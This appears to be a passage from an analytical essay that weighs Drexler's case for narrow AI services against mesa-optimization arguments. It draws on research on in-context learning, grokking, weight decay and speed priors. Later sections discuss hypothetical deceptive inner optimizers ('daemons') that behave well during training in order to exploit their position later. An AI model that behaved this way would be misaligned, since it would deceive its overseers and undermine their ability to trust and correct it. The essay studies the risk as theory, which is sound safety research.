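A probability of one half gives a loss of 1 bit, one eighth gives 3 bits, and certainty gives 0. Gradient descent adjusts the parameters to lower the average loss over the whole collection of texts. (These bits measure how unexpected a token was, not how strongly a process selected a system, although both count halvings.)

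Suppose a training text contains the line "347 + 285 = 632", with each digit as a separate token. A model that has learned only that three digits follow the equals sign gives each correct digit a probability of one tenth. Its loss is 3.3 bits per digit, or about 10 bits on the whole answer. A model that adds the columns but can't carry narrows the first digit to 5 or 6 and the second to 2 or 3, and gets the last one right. Its loss is about 2 bits. A model that can carry, and gives each correct digit a probability of 99 percent, has a loss of 0.04 bits on the whole answer.

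Learning to add lowers a model's prediction loss by almost 10 bits per sum. But if only one token in a million begins the answer to a sum, the average reduction is about 0.00001 bits per token. A small improvement in placing commas that saved 0.01 bits on one token in ten would lower the average loss a hundred times as much. Because gradient descent reduces the average loss, common patterns dominate the early adjustments, which helps explain why models learn some skills late.

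Even if sums are rare in text, a large enough collection makes addition worth learning. At one sum per million tokens, a trillion tokens contain a million sums. There are 320,400 ways to add two three-digit numbers and get a three-digit answer, and storing them all would take far more of the network's capacity than a rule for carrying. The rule has the same advantage over stored sums that a maze-solving program has over a stored path.

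Hardly any ability is irrelevant to predicting text this varied. Arithmetic helps predict textbooks, chemistry helps predict lab reports, and route planning helps predict travel directions. Optimization therefore has very little to remove in the way Drexler describes.

### From GPT-2 to current models

Brown and colleagues built GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* (von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues, 2023) credits them with establishing that large language models can learn a new task from a few examples in the prompt, the text a user gives the model. This ability is called in-context learning.

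For example, a prompt might list three English animal names with their Portuguese equivalents and then a fourth English name by itself. The most likely continuation is the missing Portuguese word, so the model supplies it without any change to its parameters. Its developers never set it this exercise. Training on next-token prediction rewards this ability because ordinary texts are full of glossaries, tables and lists whose later entries follow the pattern of the earlier ones.

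The leading models of late 2026 can write large programs and work on difficult mathematics, but next-token prediction is only the first stage of their training. Developers then train them to follow instructions, and after that use reinforcement learning on tasks such as programming. This later training accounts for much of their ability to work through a long assignment, so that ability is poor evidence of what prediction alone can produce. Broad knowledge, a command of many languages and the ability to learn from examples in a prompt are better evidence, since GPT-3 already had them after training only on prediction.

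### A learning procedure inside the predictor

In-context learning complicates Drexler's separation between learning algorithms and the products developers make with them. Von Oswald and colleagues examined small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, and found that training on prediction alone had produced a learning algorithm inside them.

The training data were sequences of number lists instead of text. In the simplest version, a program produced each list by multiplying the previous one by a table of numbers, W, and adding a little noise. Every sequence had its own random W, so a network couldn't do well by memorizing one and had to infer the rule from the lists it had already received. The loss was the squared difference between the predicted list and the true one.

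A sequence of single numbers shows what such a procedure does. In 8, 4, 2, 1, each number is φ times the one before. Starting from φ = 0, one step of gradient descent on the squared errors gives

new φ = φ + η × Σ (earlier number) × (later number − φ × earlier number)

where the sum runs over neighboring pairs and η sets the size of the step. With η = 0.01, the first step moves φ to 0.42 and the next moves it to 0.487. The correct value is 0.5. In the transformer, the equivalent of φ isn't a parameter that training sets. It exists only among the numbers that the network computes while it processes one sequence.

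Von Oswald and colleagues proved that one layer of a simplified transformer can carry out one such step, and found that trained single-layer networks did so almost exactly. Deeper simplified networks had learned a compact procedure. The researchers could replace the 3,200 parameters in each attention unit (the part that combines information from different positions) with an expression that used only 16, and the predictions barely got worse.

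Standard transformers were harder to analyze. The errors of seven-layer models fell along the sequence almost exactly as they would under seven steps of a related algorithm. The correct next item also became easier to decode from each successive layer. This is good but indirect evidence, since another procedure might produce a similar curve.

The researchers then tested the trained networks on a task outside their training. Each prompt listed inputs and outputs that followed an unknown linear rule, and ended with a new input. The error fell as the number of examples grew, so the procedure transferred. The transfer was imperfect because the early layers pair every item with the next one. That works for an ordinary sequence, but in a list of separate examples it also pairs each example's output with the next example's input. With ten examples, nine of the 19 pairs are false. Adding a separator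 token tuned for this task reduced the error considerably.

Von Oswald and colleagues call the procedure a mesa-optimizer and present it as a toy example of what Hubinger and colleagues described. The example supports the claim that training can produce optimization nobody designed, even on a task as plain as predicting the next item, but not the claim that the internal objective will differ from the training objective in a harmful way. The procedure reduces prediction errors on the current sequence, which is very close to the training objective, and it adjusts a small predictive model instead of choosing among actions in the world. A skeptic could also say that fitting a line is just applying a formula, and that calling it an optimizer stretches a word with no agreed definition.

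It is also unclear how much of this happens in large language models. Earlier research found evidence in them of a different mechanism, the induction head, which looks for similar items earlier in the text and copies what came after them. As these synthetic sequences got longer, copying did much worse than fitting a rule. But language is very different from such sequences, and von Oswald and colleagues say the phenomenon needs more study outside their controlled setting.

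A service with frozen parameters can still learn from its prompt during a job, although what it learns disappears when the job ends. Shah's worry about unnoticed learning therefore applies to a frozen model with a long enough prompt.

### Traces of prediction in other tasks

Abilities that a model acquires through prediction can show signs of that training. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) looked for such signs in two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They recommend studying a system by considering the problem it developed to solve, as biologists do with animals. For example, Clark's nutcrackers store thousands of seeds each year and do better on tests of spatial memory than scrub jays, which depend much less on stored food.

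Language models are trained to predict internet text. McCoy and colleagues therefore expected them to do better when the task, the input or the correct answer was common in such text, even if a fixed rule determined the answer. The researchers tested this on eleven tasks, and the table shows some of GPT-4's results.

| Task | What varied | Accuracy when common (%) | Accuracy when rare (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
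| Decode a simple cipher | Correct answer | 51 | 13 |
| Reverse a list of words | Correct answer | 97 | 53 |
| Encode a sentence in a cipher | Input | 21 | 11 |
| Translate into Pig Latin | Variant of the task | 42 | 23 |

The researchers moved every letter of a sentence 12 places along the alphabet and asked GPT-4 to move them back. The sentence was "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning." GPT-4 answered, "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." It decoded the same sentence correctly with a shift of 13 places, which is over 100 times as common in internet text. GPT-4 could also multiply 328 by 9/5 and add 32, the formula for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. When the researchers changed the numbers to 7/5 and 31, it answered 457.6 instead of 490.2.

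A good predictor that is unsure of the letters should make this kind of mistake. Suppose, using invented figures, that the coded letters favor the right sentence over a wrong one by 20 to 1, but the wrong sentence is 100 times as common in ordinary text. Together, these favor the wrong sentence by 5 to 1. Giving this much weight to how common a sentence is makes sense for predicting internet text, but it is a bad way to decode a message.

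The training objective therefore constrained what GPT-4 did on tasks far from ordinary text, and researchers could predict the direction of the errors from the objective, which gives Drexler some support. But a developer couldn't rely on this constraint for safety, because a model that decodes unlikely sentences 13 percent of the time has the ability to do so, and someone who cared about the message could ask many times.

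McCoy and colleagues chose tasks where they expected failures, so their figures don't show how often GPT-4 failed in ordinary use. They also left instruction training out of their analysis, because they conjectured that prediction, which takes up much more of the training, does more to shape a model. Since 2023, developers have greatly expanded the training that follows prediction, and current models usually work through a problem in writing before they answer. Both changes should help with ciphers and arithmetic, so the figures in the table are a poor guide to what a current model can do. They are still good evidence that a model can be highly accurate on a common version of a task without having learned the general rule.

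### Predicting orbits without gravity

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues tested whether a model that predicts well has learned the rule behind its data. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems. Given the positions of the planets and their sun at regular intervals, the model had to predict the next position. On new solar systems, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99 percent of the variation in position.

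People could predict orbits well before they understood them. In the 17th century, Johannes Kepler described the paths of planets as ellipses, with no account of why they move that way. Newton later explained them with a law that gives the force between two bodies from their masses and the distance between them:

F ∝ m₁m₂ / r²

Vafa and colleagues tested whether the model had learned anything like this by fine-tuning it to output the force on a planet. They supplied 1 percent of the correct forces for orbits in our solar system, and the model's predictions for the rest were poor. They then fine-tuned it on the strength of the force in a larger set of simulated systems, and used software to find the formula that best matched its outputs. Five samples of solar systems produced five different formulas, none of them close to Newton's. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), so distance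 had no effect.

A planet's mass is almost impossible to infer from its path, because a light planet and a somewhat heavier one follow the same orbit. Requiring the model to infer masses would therefore make the test unfair. In the test on our own solar system, Vafa and colleagues addressed this by scaling the forces so that the largest in each sequence was always 1. In the larger test, they gave the model two correct forces from every system it would face, so it only had to account for distance. A simple method given the true masses, positions and velocities easily recovered Newton's law from the same kind of data.

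The model had become extremely good at its task without learning the closely related force law. This is roughly what Drexler would expect, since extrapolating an ellipse doesn't require knowing the force. The result fits badly with Yudkowsky's view that training tends to find a simple core that works everywhere, because Newton's law is about as short and general as a solution can be. But it isn't evidence that the system is lean, since Vafa and colleagues think the model relied on piecemeal rules of thumb, which may well use more of the network than one law would.

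Vafa and colleagues got a similar result in their tests on the board game Othello. Other researchers had trained networks to predict Othello moves and could then read the positions of the pieces from the networks' internal numbers. Von Oswald and colleagues cite such work as evidence that prediction can lead a network to discover the hidden state of the world. But a network can contain information that doesn't affect what it learns next, and Vafa and colleagues tested whether the information had that effect.

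They gave each of a set of boards a random label, 0 or 1, and fine-tuned a network on 100 labeled games. If the network treated the board as what matters, then different orders of play that lead to the same board should get the same label. A transformer trained on 20 million games scored 0.70 on this test, where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. An untrained one scored 0.71. Training also made the transformer worse at telling different boards apart, with a drop from 0.84 to 0.62. (Some other types of network gained a lot on the first measure, so this isn't true of prediction in general.)

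All the networks tended to confuse boards that allow the same next moves. When Vafa and colleagues asked a network to reconstruct the whole board, it often put pieces on the wrong squares but still produced a board with exactly the same legal moves as the real one. Training had rewarded only predicting moves, and the network had kept the information about the board needed to do that.

The orbit and Othello networks were small, and each learned from data on a single subject. The method also requires researchers to specify in advance what structure they are looking for, so it could miss a coherent one that nobody has thought to test. Still, the contrast with the number sequences suggests that prediction builds abilities that help predict some part of the data, and that these abilities transfer to other tasks that need them. The transformers that learned to fit linear rules could use the same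 procedure on a list of examples because both tasks required it, whereas the orbit model had never needed the force to predict orbits.

### A narrow score and a wide range of cases

Language models look like a strong counterexample to Drexler's view, since developers optimized them for a bounded task and got general systems. A defender of his view could answer that only the objective was narrow. The training texts cover nearly everything people write about, so the number of distinct cases (N in Hubinger and colleagues' model) is enormous. McCoy and colleagues also treat the training task and the training data as separate influences on the resulting model.

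The orbit model supports this answer. It had the same objective and type of network as a language model, but it was trained only on orbits and became a specialist. The generality of language models must therefore come more from the variety of their text than from their objective. But this brings Drexler's position closer to that of his critics, because a bounded objective clearly did not keep these systems narrow, though a restricted range of training cases would have.

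Drexler can still point to his other condition, that the objective must penalize resource use. Developers fix a language model's size before training, so its abilities must share limited capacity, but the prediction loss doesn't penalize the model for using that capacity. Ordinary next-token prediction therefore doesn't test his full claim.

Broad competence is also different from having an objective of one's own. In 2019, Drexler argued that human life goals do not emerge from learning bounded tasks, even an unlimited range of them. He suspects that people expect otherwise because in biology a single creature learns from its own experience, acts on it and competes to survive. A predictor gains nothing from what happens after its prediction. The internal objective that von Oswald and colleagues found in their networks concerned only the sequence they were processing.

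This argument is more convincing for predicting orbits than for predicting text, because a model that predicts people's writing can continue it in the voice of someone pursuing a goal. A bounded training objective does not limit what people do with the model's outputs, and if another program carries out whatever the model writes, it may not matter much whether the goal belongs to the model or to a character.

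Drexler thought that flexible skills in the human world carry special risks that a narrow skill such as theorem proving does not. His example was the chatbot XiaoIce, whose training objectives included forming supportive emotional relationships with people and making conversations as long as possible. But these risks come from what developers reward and how they use the product, and he didn't think general competence alone produced them.

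### The translator that would never plan a route

Drexler's most concrete prediction was that "an efficient text-translation system will never plan a vehicle path", and he listed vehicle guidance among the abilities that would be reliably absent from a translator. The prediction covers only what a translator can do and leaves open what it might know.

The networks that Google trained on pairs of sentences could output only translations, so it was safe to predict that they would have no unrelated abilities. That prediction is much less safe for a general language model that is instructed to translate, as the models in the recent translation competitions were. The model's parameters are the same whatever the instruction is, so if it can suggest a driving route across Lisbon when asked, it still has that ability while it translates a contract.

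Customers may never notice a translator's other abilities, because the company that sells it can restrict what people submit and check that each output is a translation. These precautions are reasonable, but they control access to abilities the translator still has. Drexler expected optimization to remove those abilities, which would protect the company even if its checks failed.

He has two good defenses. First, suggesting a route in words is very different from steering a car through traffic, which requires cameras and moment-to-moment control that text prediction doesn't provide. Second, his prediction was about *efficient* translation systems, which excludes general models not optimized for translation alone. But this second defense means his prediction gives no assurance to customers of the general models that developers now use for translation.

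Efficiency in Drexler's sense can also differ from what is cheapest for a company. In an invented example, a dedicated translator costs 10 to train and 1 per million words to run. A general model costs 1,000 to train, but 500 businesses share it, so each pays 2. Because it is larger, it costs 2 per million words to run. The general model is cheaper for any company that translates fewer than 8 million words, even though most of what it contains has nothing to do with translation.

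So whether the market favors Drexler's lean translator depends on how heavily people use it and how widely they can share the general model. A company with enough translation work could also take the general model and train it further on translation alone. Drexler anticipated something like this when he wrote that extracting and refining skills from a trained system can be easier than learning equivalent skills from experience. A translator made this way would keep whatever ability the general model had to plan a route, unless the further training removed it.

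## What training charges for: size, simplicity and speed

Further training would remove the translator's ability to plan routes only if keeping it made the system score worse. Drexler assumes that unused abilities waste resources, but in an ordinary neural network they may use very few.

### The cost of a mechanism nobody needs

A layer that turns 1,000 numbers into 1,000 others has a million weights, the parameters that multiply its inputs. It normally performs a million multiplications on every pass, even if half the weights belong to a mechanism that never affects the answer. *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* describes this fixed budget of computation. A penalty on computing time would change nothing here, because every setting of the weights takes the same time.

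Other designs vary how much computation they use. A language model that reasons in writing can write more or less before it answers, and developers can penalize longer reasoning. In a standard network, though, an unused mechanism has only two drawbacks.

The first is competition for capacity. Parameters that store facts about roads can't also store irregular verbs, and mechanisms can interfere with one another. The strength of this competition depends on how full the network is. As with the resource cap in the earlier pricing example, this competition removes a useless ability only if something better needs the space.

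A limit on network size removes surplus mechanisms, but it can also favor general ones. Hubinger and colleagues point out that training will get as much performance as it can out of a network of limited size, and they expect this to favor compressed procedures such as learned optimizers.

The second cost is regularization, a term or procedure in training that penalizes complexity.

### Weight decay

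Weight decay is a common form of regularization. It adds the squares of the parameters to the training loss:

total loss = task loss + (α / 2) × (θ₁² + θ₂² + … + θₙ²)

The θs are the network's parameters, and α sets the strength of the penalty. In a closely related version, each training step shrinks every parameter directly:

new θ = (1 − ηλ) × θ − η × slope

Here η is the step size, λ is the decay strength, and the slope is the rate at which the task loss rises with θ. The two versions can behave differently under some training methods, as Kim (2026) argues in *Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock*.

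Suppose ηλ is 0.001 and a mechanism has stopped affecting the task loss. Only weight decay now changes its weights, so they halve about every 693 steps. After 10,000 steps they are less than a ten-thousandth of their original size. Weight decay therefore removes machinery that adds nothing, as Drexler's argument requires. It also shrinks the weights of useful mechanisms, but there the gradient of the task loss counteracts the decay.

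Weight decay penalizes a useful mechanism according to the sum of its squared weights. A mechanism with a single weight of 3 adds 9 to that sum, while one with 400 weights of 0.1 adds only 4, although it has far more parts. The penalty doesn't measure how long a program is or how long it takes to run. It also counts shared weights only once, so an off-task ability that uses exactly the same weights as the task adds nothing to the penalty.

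### When a general rule is cheaper than a memorized table

In 2021, Power and colleagues found that a small network could memorize its training examples, do badly on new ones, and then start getting the new ones right after much more training. They called this grokking.

*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) mainly studies small transformers that learn addition modulo 113. This works like a clock with 113 hours, so 100 + 20 gives 7. There are 12,769 such sums, and the network trains on some of them. It can get these right by memorizing them or by learning a general rule, which here uses trigonometry. It learns to memorize first. But with enough training sums, the rule gives equally confident answers with smaller weights, so shifting from memorization to the rule can keep lowering the total loss after every training answer is correct. Training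 then strengthens the rule and weakens the memorized answers.

Memorization needs more weight for each additional example, while the rule doesn't. To use invented figures, if memorizing took 1 unit of weight per sum and the rule took 1,000 units in total, memorizing would need less weight for 500 training sums, and the rule would need less for 5,000. Varma and colleagues tested the idea by training some networks on random answers, which follow no rule. The weights these networks needed for a given level of confidence grew with the number of examples, but the weights needed by networks that had learned the rule did not.

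They also predicted that a network could lose the rule again. They trained networks on every sum until the networks made no mistakes, then continued training them on only a small subset. Below a critical subset size, accuracy on the remaining sums dropped sharply to near zero. Near that size, they expected that a network might end up with a mixture of the rule and memorized answers. In 200 runs on training sets slightly larger than the critical size, at least six networks finished with clearly middling accuracy on new sums.

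The strength of the weight decay made almost no difference to the dataset size at which networks lost the rule. In the earlier translator example, a stronger penalty removed causal reasoning because the translator could do without it. Here the two mechanisms do the same job and a stronger penalty penalizes both, so the number of cases determines which one the network uses.

These experiments give Drexler some support, because the penalty on size removed machinery that had become redundant. They support his critics more, because the penalty favored the general procedure, which remained and could solve sums not included in training. However, this procedure is general only within its task of adding numbers modulo 113, so it is no evidence that a translator will learn to plan routes, or that training will produce a learned optimizer.

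Varma and colleagues mention a result closer to run-time learning. Singh and colleagues found that when a network was trained without weight decay, its ability to learn from examples in its prompt later gave way to answers stored in its weights. With weight decay, the ability remained strong. Varma and colleagues suggest the same explanation, that learning from the prompt is a general procedure and needs less weight than storing many answers. If they are right, ordinary regularization can preserve a learning procedure inside a frozen system.

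### Later work on grokking

Weight decay can't fully explain grokking, because networks sometimes grok without it, though more slowly. Varma and colleagues call their account incomplete for this reason and suspect that gradient descent itself has a similar bias.

*Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (Gning and Dohmatob, 2026) analyzes a model simple enough to solve exactly. Each example has one faint input that always reveals the right answer and many inputs that are pure noise. With 400 examples and 360 noise inputs, the system can get most training answers right from accidental patterns in the noise. It can't fit them all that way, so training on the remaining error gradually leads it to use the faint input, even without weight decay.

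Weight decay can prevent this. Using a faint input takes large weights to amplify it, and the penalty falls on large weights. In the model, the final strength of the useful feature is

max(0, 1 − λ / (εq))

where ε is the strength of the faint input and q is the share of the training signal that noise can't explain, about 0.1 in this case. With ε = 0.01 and λ = 0.001, the result is 0, so the system discards the only input that helps on new examples. If the input is ten times as strong, the same weight decay leaves the feature at 90 percent of full strength. The formula works like the price in the earlier example, but the price here removes the general solution and leaves the memorized one.

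Experiments with ordinary networks also show that weight decay is useful only within a limited range. *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Facilitating Grokking in Multilayer Perceptrons* (2026) describes evidence that too little leaves a network with memorized answers, while too much keeps it from forming the representation it needs to generalize. Within the useful range, stronger decay makes the network shift from memorizing to generalizing sooner. Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026) report in *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* that the delay before this shift was roughly inversely proportional to the strength of the decay across 293 training runs. Their theory attributes the delay to the time weight decay needs to shrink the large weights of the memorized solution. At settings where AdamW, a widely used training method, reliably produced grokking, plain gradient descent never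 did.

Small weights are not essential to grokking. *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters* (2025) penalized the absolute values of the weights instead of their squares, and networks still grokked even though the sum of squares rose. Different penalties can therefore favor the general rule for addition, and researchers need to know which penalty a developer used before they can say which solutions it favors.

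It is unclear how far any of this extends to language models. Varma and colleagues think the change in modular addition is sudden because there is nothing between a memorized table and a complete rule. Language depends on many mechanisms that differ in how quickly networks learn them and how much weight they need. Varma and colleagues expect the general idea to carry over, but not as a clear competition between two solutions.

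### Short programs and fast programs

Theoretical arguments about learned optimizers mostly concern a program's length or running time, and the two criteria can favor opposite solutions. According to *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search*, the shortest sorting program is probably one that shuffles the list at random until it is in order. For ten different items, this takes 3,628,800 shuffles on average. A table of how to sort every possible order of the items would need only one lookup, but it would have 3,628,800 entries.

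Simplicity pressure, a preference for short descriptions, favors the shuffling program, while speed pressure, a preference for little computation at run time, favors the table. Hubinger and colleagues therefore expect learned optimizers to be more likely when training penalizes description length and less likely when it penalizes computation time. If the penalty on run-time computation is high, it makes sense for training to produce good rules of thumb in advance.

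The term "speed prior" comes from Schmidhuber's *The Speed Prior* (2002). Hubinger's *Musings on the Speed Prior* (2022) considers whether a preference for fast computation would make AI systems safer. In one example, a system learns to simulate spheres bouncing in a box, and in training most of them collide only with near neighbors. Simplicity pressure should lead the system to learn one rule for collisions between any two spheres, while speed pressure should lead it to check only neighbors. With 1,000 spheres that each have ten neighbors, this reduces the pairs to check from 499,500 to 5,000, but the system fails once the spheres start to mix.

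The faster system is the kind of specialist Drexler expects efficient design to produce. A service that handles only the cases it was built for is less likely to have surprising abilities, but it will fail more often on legitimate, slightly unusual work. Diverse training data would reduce these failures because the general rule would then improve results enough to justify its computing time.

Speed pressure might also work against hidden aims. *Deception?! I ain't got time for that!* (2022) argues that a program which behaves well in training for reasons of its own must use computation for deceptive planning, so a preference for fast programs may help exclude it. Hubinger replies that a system with memory could work out once that it should behave well, store that conclusion, and then just look it up, so removing the hidden reasoning would save little computation. A faster program may also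 be longer, and a penalty on both length and running time could still favor the deceptive one.

Hubinger also argues from experiments that selecting for speed could hurt performance. As researchers enlarge a network, its errors on new data often rise until it is just big enough to fit the training data, and then fall again. If size is a proxy for running time, the fastest network that fits the training data is one of the worst on new data. A commenter objected that these experiments make networks wider, which has little effect on speed because the units in a layer work in parallel. Hubinger had accepted in the post itself that penalizing depth, the number of layers, appears compatible with good performance. "Speed" can mean total arithmetic or the number of steps in sequence, and *Getting up to speed on the speed prior in 2022* warns that it isn't clear how directly either idea applies to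 neural networks.

### Adding a speed charge to the toy model

The toy model of Hubinger and colleagues has no penalty for run-time search, but one is easy to add. Suppose training subtracts s points for each bit of search the system does on a case. (This extension and its numbers are an illustration and don't come from the paper.) Training then maximizes

score per case = (P − f(x)) / N + x − s·x

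As before, N is the number of distinct cases, and building a searcher that does x bits of search takes f(x) of the P training bits. An extra bit of search is now worth only 1 − s, so the best amount is where

f′(x) = N(1 − s)

With f(x) = x², this gives x = N(1 − s)/2. The table assumes 10,000 bits of training. Its last column shows the optimization each case receives, before subtracting the charge.

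| Charge per bit of search (s) | Search with 4 cases | Search with 100 cases | Total per case with 100 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 50 | 125 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 25 | 118.75 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 5 | 104.75 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 100 |

A penalty of 0.5 halves the search in both services but lowers the larger one's total by only 5 percent. Even then, the service with 100 cases searches far more than the one with four cases does without any penalty. Reducing the larger service's search to 2 bits would take a penalty of 0.96.

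The penalty also needs strong training to constrain the system, and in this respect the model supports Drexler. With 100 cases and only 100 bits of training, search stays at 10 bits despite a penalty of 0.5, because the lack of training already keeps it well below the new optimum of 25.

If any search needs 1,000 bits of basic machinery before it can work, the penalty can eliminate it. With 100 cases and 10,000 bits of training, search improves the system only if the penalty is below about 0.37. Above that, the best system has no search, and its total per case is 100, compared with 115 for the best system under no penalty. A developer who used the penalty to exclude learned optimizers would have to accept that loss.

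Training a standard network puts effectively no penalty on search that fits within the network's fixed number of steps, and a single pass can't do search that needs more. Developers could impose a penalty closer to s on systems that reason at length in writing, where each extra step takes measurable computation.

### Simplicity pressure with unlimited time

Solomonoff induction is an idealized method of prediction that favors simplicity and ignores speed. It considers every program that reproduces the data so far and halves a program's weight for each extra bit of length, so a program that runs for a billion years outweighs a slightly longer one that finishes in a second.

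The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano wrote in *Open question: are minimal circuits daemon-free?* (2018) that he was "pretty convinced" that this method has a problem with "daemons", an older term for hidden optimizers with aims of their own. He attributed the problem to "too much compute". Hubinger's *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* (2019) explains why simplicity pressure might select daemons. With unlimited time, a very short program can be a powerful optimizer with a simple objective, and for a complex enough task the shortest successful program may be such an optimizer. Many of these optimizers would perform well in training because they would benefit from being selected, perhaps by exploiting their position later. Most simple objectives are not what people want, so the shortest program is unlikely to be safe.

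In the best-known version of the argument, a short program could specify simple laws of physics and run a whole universe in which intelligent beings evolve. Those beings might work out that someone is using universes like theirs to make predictions. They could then make the program's output match the data until a false prediction would serve their purposes.

Solomonoff induction can limit how many mistakes hostile programs cause. Suppose some program of K bits generates the data exactly, and the predictor always gives the answer with the most weight behind it. Each mistake eliminates the programs that predicted wrongly, including any hostile ones, and these held at least half of the remaining weight. The total weight starts at 1 or less, and the correct program keeps its weight of 2^−K, so the predictor can make at most K mistakes. This is reassuring if mistakes are minor, but K could be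 in the thousands, and a single mistake at the wrong moment might cause a disaster.

Other critics question whether the argument matters for real systems. Nobody can run Solomonoff induction, because it requires unlimited computation. *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* calls description length a "particularly perverse" measure of complexity for a world with limited computing power, because it doesn't account for running time. A commenter on *Musings on the Speed Prior* argues that intuitions about ranking programs are almost always a poor guide to large neural networks, where the relevant factor is how likely a mechanism is to arise from the network's random starting weights. Christiano himself thought the problem could probably be patched.

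These objections seem strong enough that the Solomonoff argument shouldn't much change anyone's estimate for a translation service. A service has bounded time and resources by definition, which already excludes the case. The argument does show that a complexity penalty isn't automatically a safeguard, because a penalty that counts only length can favor the systems Drexler wants to exclude.

### Whether the smallest circuit can hide an optimizer

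Christiano suspected that selecting only for efficient computation would avoid the problem of hidden optimizers. Looking for a case simple enough to prove, he asked whether the smallest Boolean circuit that solves a task could contain one. A Boolean circuit is a network of logic gates, such as AND and OR, without loops.

His reason for doubting it is close to Drexler's reasoning about surplus machinery. Suppose a circuit predicts well because an optimizer inside it has worked out that good predictions serve its own ends. Part of the circuit then computes whether to predict well, and the result is always "yes". Replacing that part with a fixed "yes" gives a smaller circuit with equally good predictions, so the original wasn't the smallest.

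This is hard to turn into a proof. Optimizers still lack a precise definition, and a hidden optimizer's reasoning could be so entangled with the rest of the circuit that no efficient method could separate them. The researcher Wei Dai also pointed out in the comments that an optimizer might pursue something that usually leads to success, as people pursue tasty food rather than more descendants. A circuit that aimed directly at such a subgoal could be smaller than one that derived the subgoal from the real goal each time, and it would keep pursuing the subgoal even when that no longer helped. Christiano agreed and said his own argument plausibly covers only optimizers that perform well as a means to some further end.

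This concession matters for services because the maze agent that learned to reach red things has the kind of objective Dai described. If recognizing red takes less computation than recognizing a door, speed pressure would favor the wrong objective.

Hubinger and colleagues conjectured in 2019 that a minimal circuit can't be a learned optimizer at all, and called this speculative. Later that year, *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* argued that the smallest circuit for a task can behave deceptively, by which Hubinger means that it fails in new situations in a harmful way. The argument has two assumptions:

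- There is a set of tasks for which the smallest circuit with a given average score works by machine learning. It searches for a good policy (a rule for choosing actions) for whichever task it receives, and then runs that policy.
- On at least one of these tasks, the policy it finds is deceptive.

Hubinger then combines the whole set into one large task, which begins by picking one of the original tasks at random and never switches to another. For any circuit π,

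score on the combined task = average of π's scores on the original tasks

The smallest circuit that reaches the required average is therefore also the smallest that reaches the same score on the combined task. This circuit is deceptive on one part of that task, so there is a single task whose smallest circuit is deceptive.

The mathematics is correct but establishes very little. A commenter noticed that the proof never uses the assumption about search, or anything about what deception is, so it would work equally well for any other property a circuit might have. It proves only that if a set of tasks has a bad minimal circuit, then a single task does too. The case therefore depends on whether the assumptions are true.

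Hubinger's example is classifying an image using a set of training examples supplied with it. A table of answers grows with every new problem, while a learning algorithm doesn't, so learning should eventually take fewer gates. But the penalty applies to the learning algorithm and not to the policies it selects, so a fast algorithm doesn't necessarily find fast policies. It selects whatever is easiest to find, which may well be something short, and the problems of simplicity pressure then recur in the selected policies.

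One reader wasn't convinced that the smallest circuit would need to learn anything. If pressure for speed removes unnecessary reasoning about deception, it should also remove unnecessary learning and leave good heuristics that solve the tasks directly. Hubinger answered with the task of finding the lowest point of any bowl-shaped function. For a large enough set of such functions, it is hard to see what would be faster than a general procedure like gradient descent. The reader agreed that a lookup table would fail there but still expected specialized heuristics to beat general learning. *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* also rejects the premise for today's tasks and networks, but notes that Hubinger wanted to know whether a speed penalty could rule out deception completely, a much stricter test than whether it usually helps.

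Christiano later called the argument "a reasonably convincing negative answer" to his question, but he didn't give up on speed penalties. He suggested that people who evaluate a system's predictions could learn why a penalty on computation makes a search safer, and then prefer predictions from searches that use one. Training would then reward the system for penalizing computation in its own searches. He thought it "totally unclear" whether this would work. Hubinger concluded in a 2022 post that more speed pressure would probably make systems safer, but that there was a reasonable chance it would make them less competitive.

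The first assumption looks doubtful for a translator that handles each short text separately, since that job doesn't require learning a new skill, but it is much more plausible for a research service that has to master an unfamiliar subject during a week-long job. A developer could penalize every second of the research service's computing time and still have little control over what kind of solution it learns.

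## What pruning, distillation and specialization remove in practice

Developers who want a lean service can delete parts of a finished network, copy its behavior into a new one, limit the number of working connections, or penalize the network for each word of reasoning. These methods apply the deliberate pressure that Drexler recommends, so they are a fairer test of his claim than weight decay, which developers mostly use to improve accuracy on new data.

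### When narrow training fails

The most direct way to get a narrow service is to train a new network only on its task. This didn't work at all for an artificial task that Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark built in *On the creation of narrow AI* (2025).

The network receives 64 random ones and zeros, plus four switches. Each switch stands for a fixed set of four of the 64 positions, and the network has to learn these positions from examples. If one switch is on, the network must output whether the number of ones in that switch's set is odd or even. If all four are on, it must do the same for all 16 positions together.

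Michaud and colleagues trained 40 networks on the 16-position task alone, and none had learned it after 2 billion examples. They trained another 40 on an equal mixture of that task and the four small ones, and 27 of these learned the 16-position task, typically within 200 million examples, only a fifth of which came from that task.

A network can't learn the large task position by position, because answers based on only 15 of the 16 positions are no better than guessing. There are about 490 trillion ways to choose 16 positions from 64, but only 635,376 ways to choose four. Once a network has the four small answers, it only needs to combine them.

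This weakens Drexler's argument less than it may seem to, because the small tasks are parts of the large one and learning them contributes to learning it. But it means developers can't always keep a service narrow by restricting its training examples. Michaud and colleagues call their task fairly contrived and point out that self-driving cars don't have to learn from a broad collection of text.

### Cutting parts out of a network

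Pruning starts from a network that already works. Developers switch off one neuron (a unit together with its incoming and outgoing weights) and measure how much the loss on the wanted task changes. They repeat this for every neuron, delete those that matter least, and train the remaining network a little more to recover lost performance.

Michaud and colleagues used pruning to try to remove one of two skills from small networks while keeping the other. Each skill was to tell whether a count was odd or even, and the two used separate input positions. Even after the networks had been pruned as far as possible without losing the wanted skill, a little training often partly restored the other one. How entangled the two skills were depended heavily on the network's random starting weights. Skills may therefore share neurons even when they have no input positions in common.

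They then added a penalty before pruning:

total loss = task loss + λ × (sum over neurons of √(sum of the neuron's squared weights))

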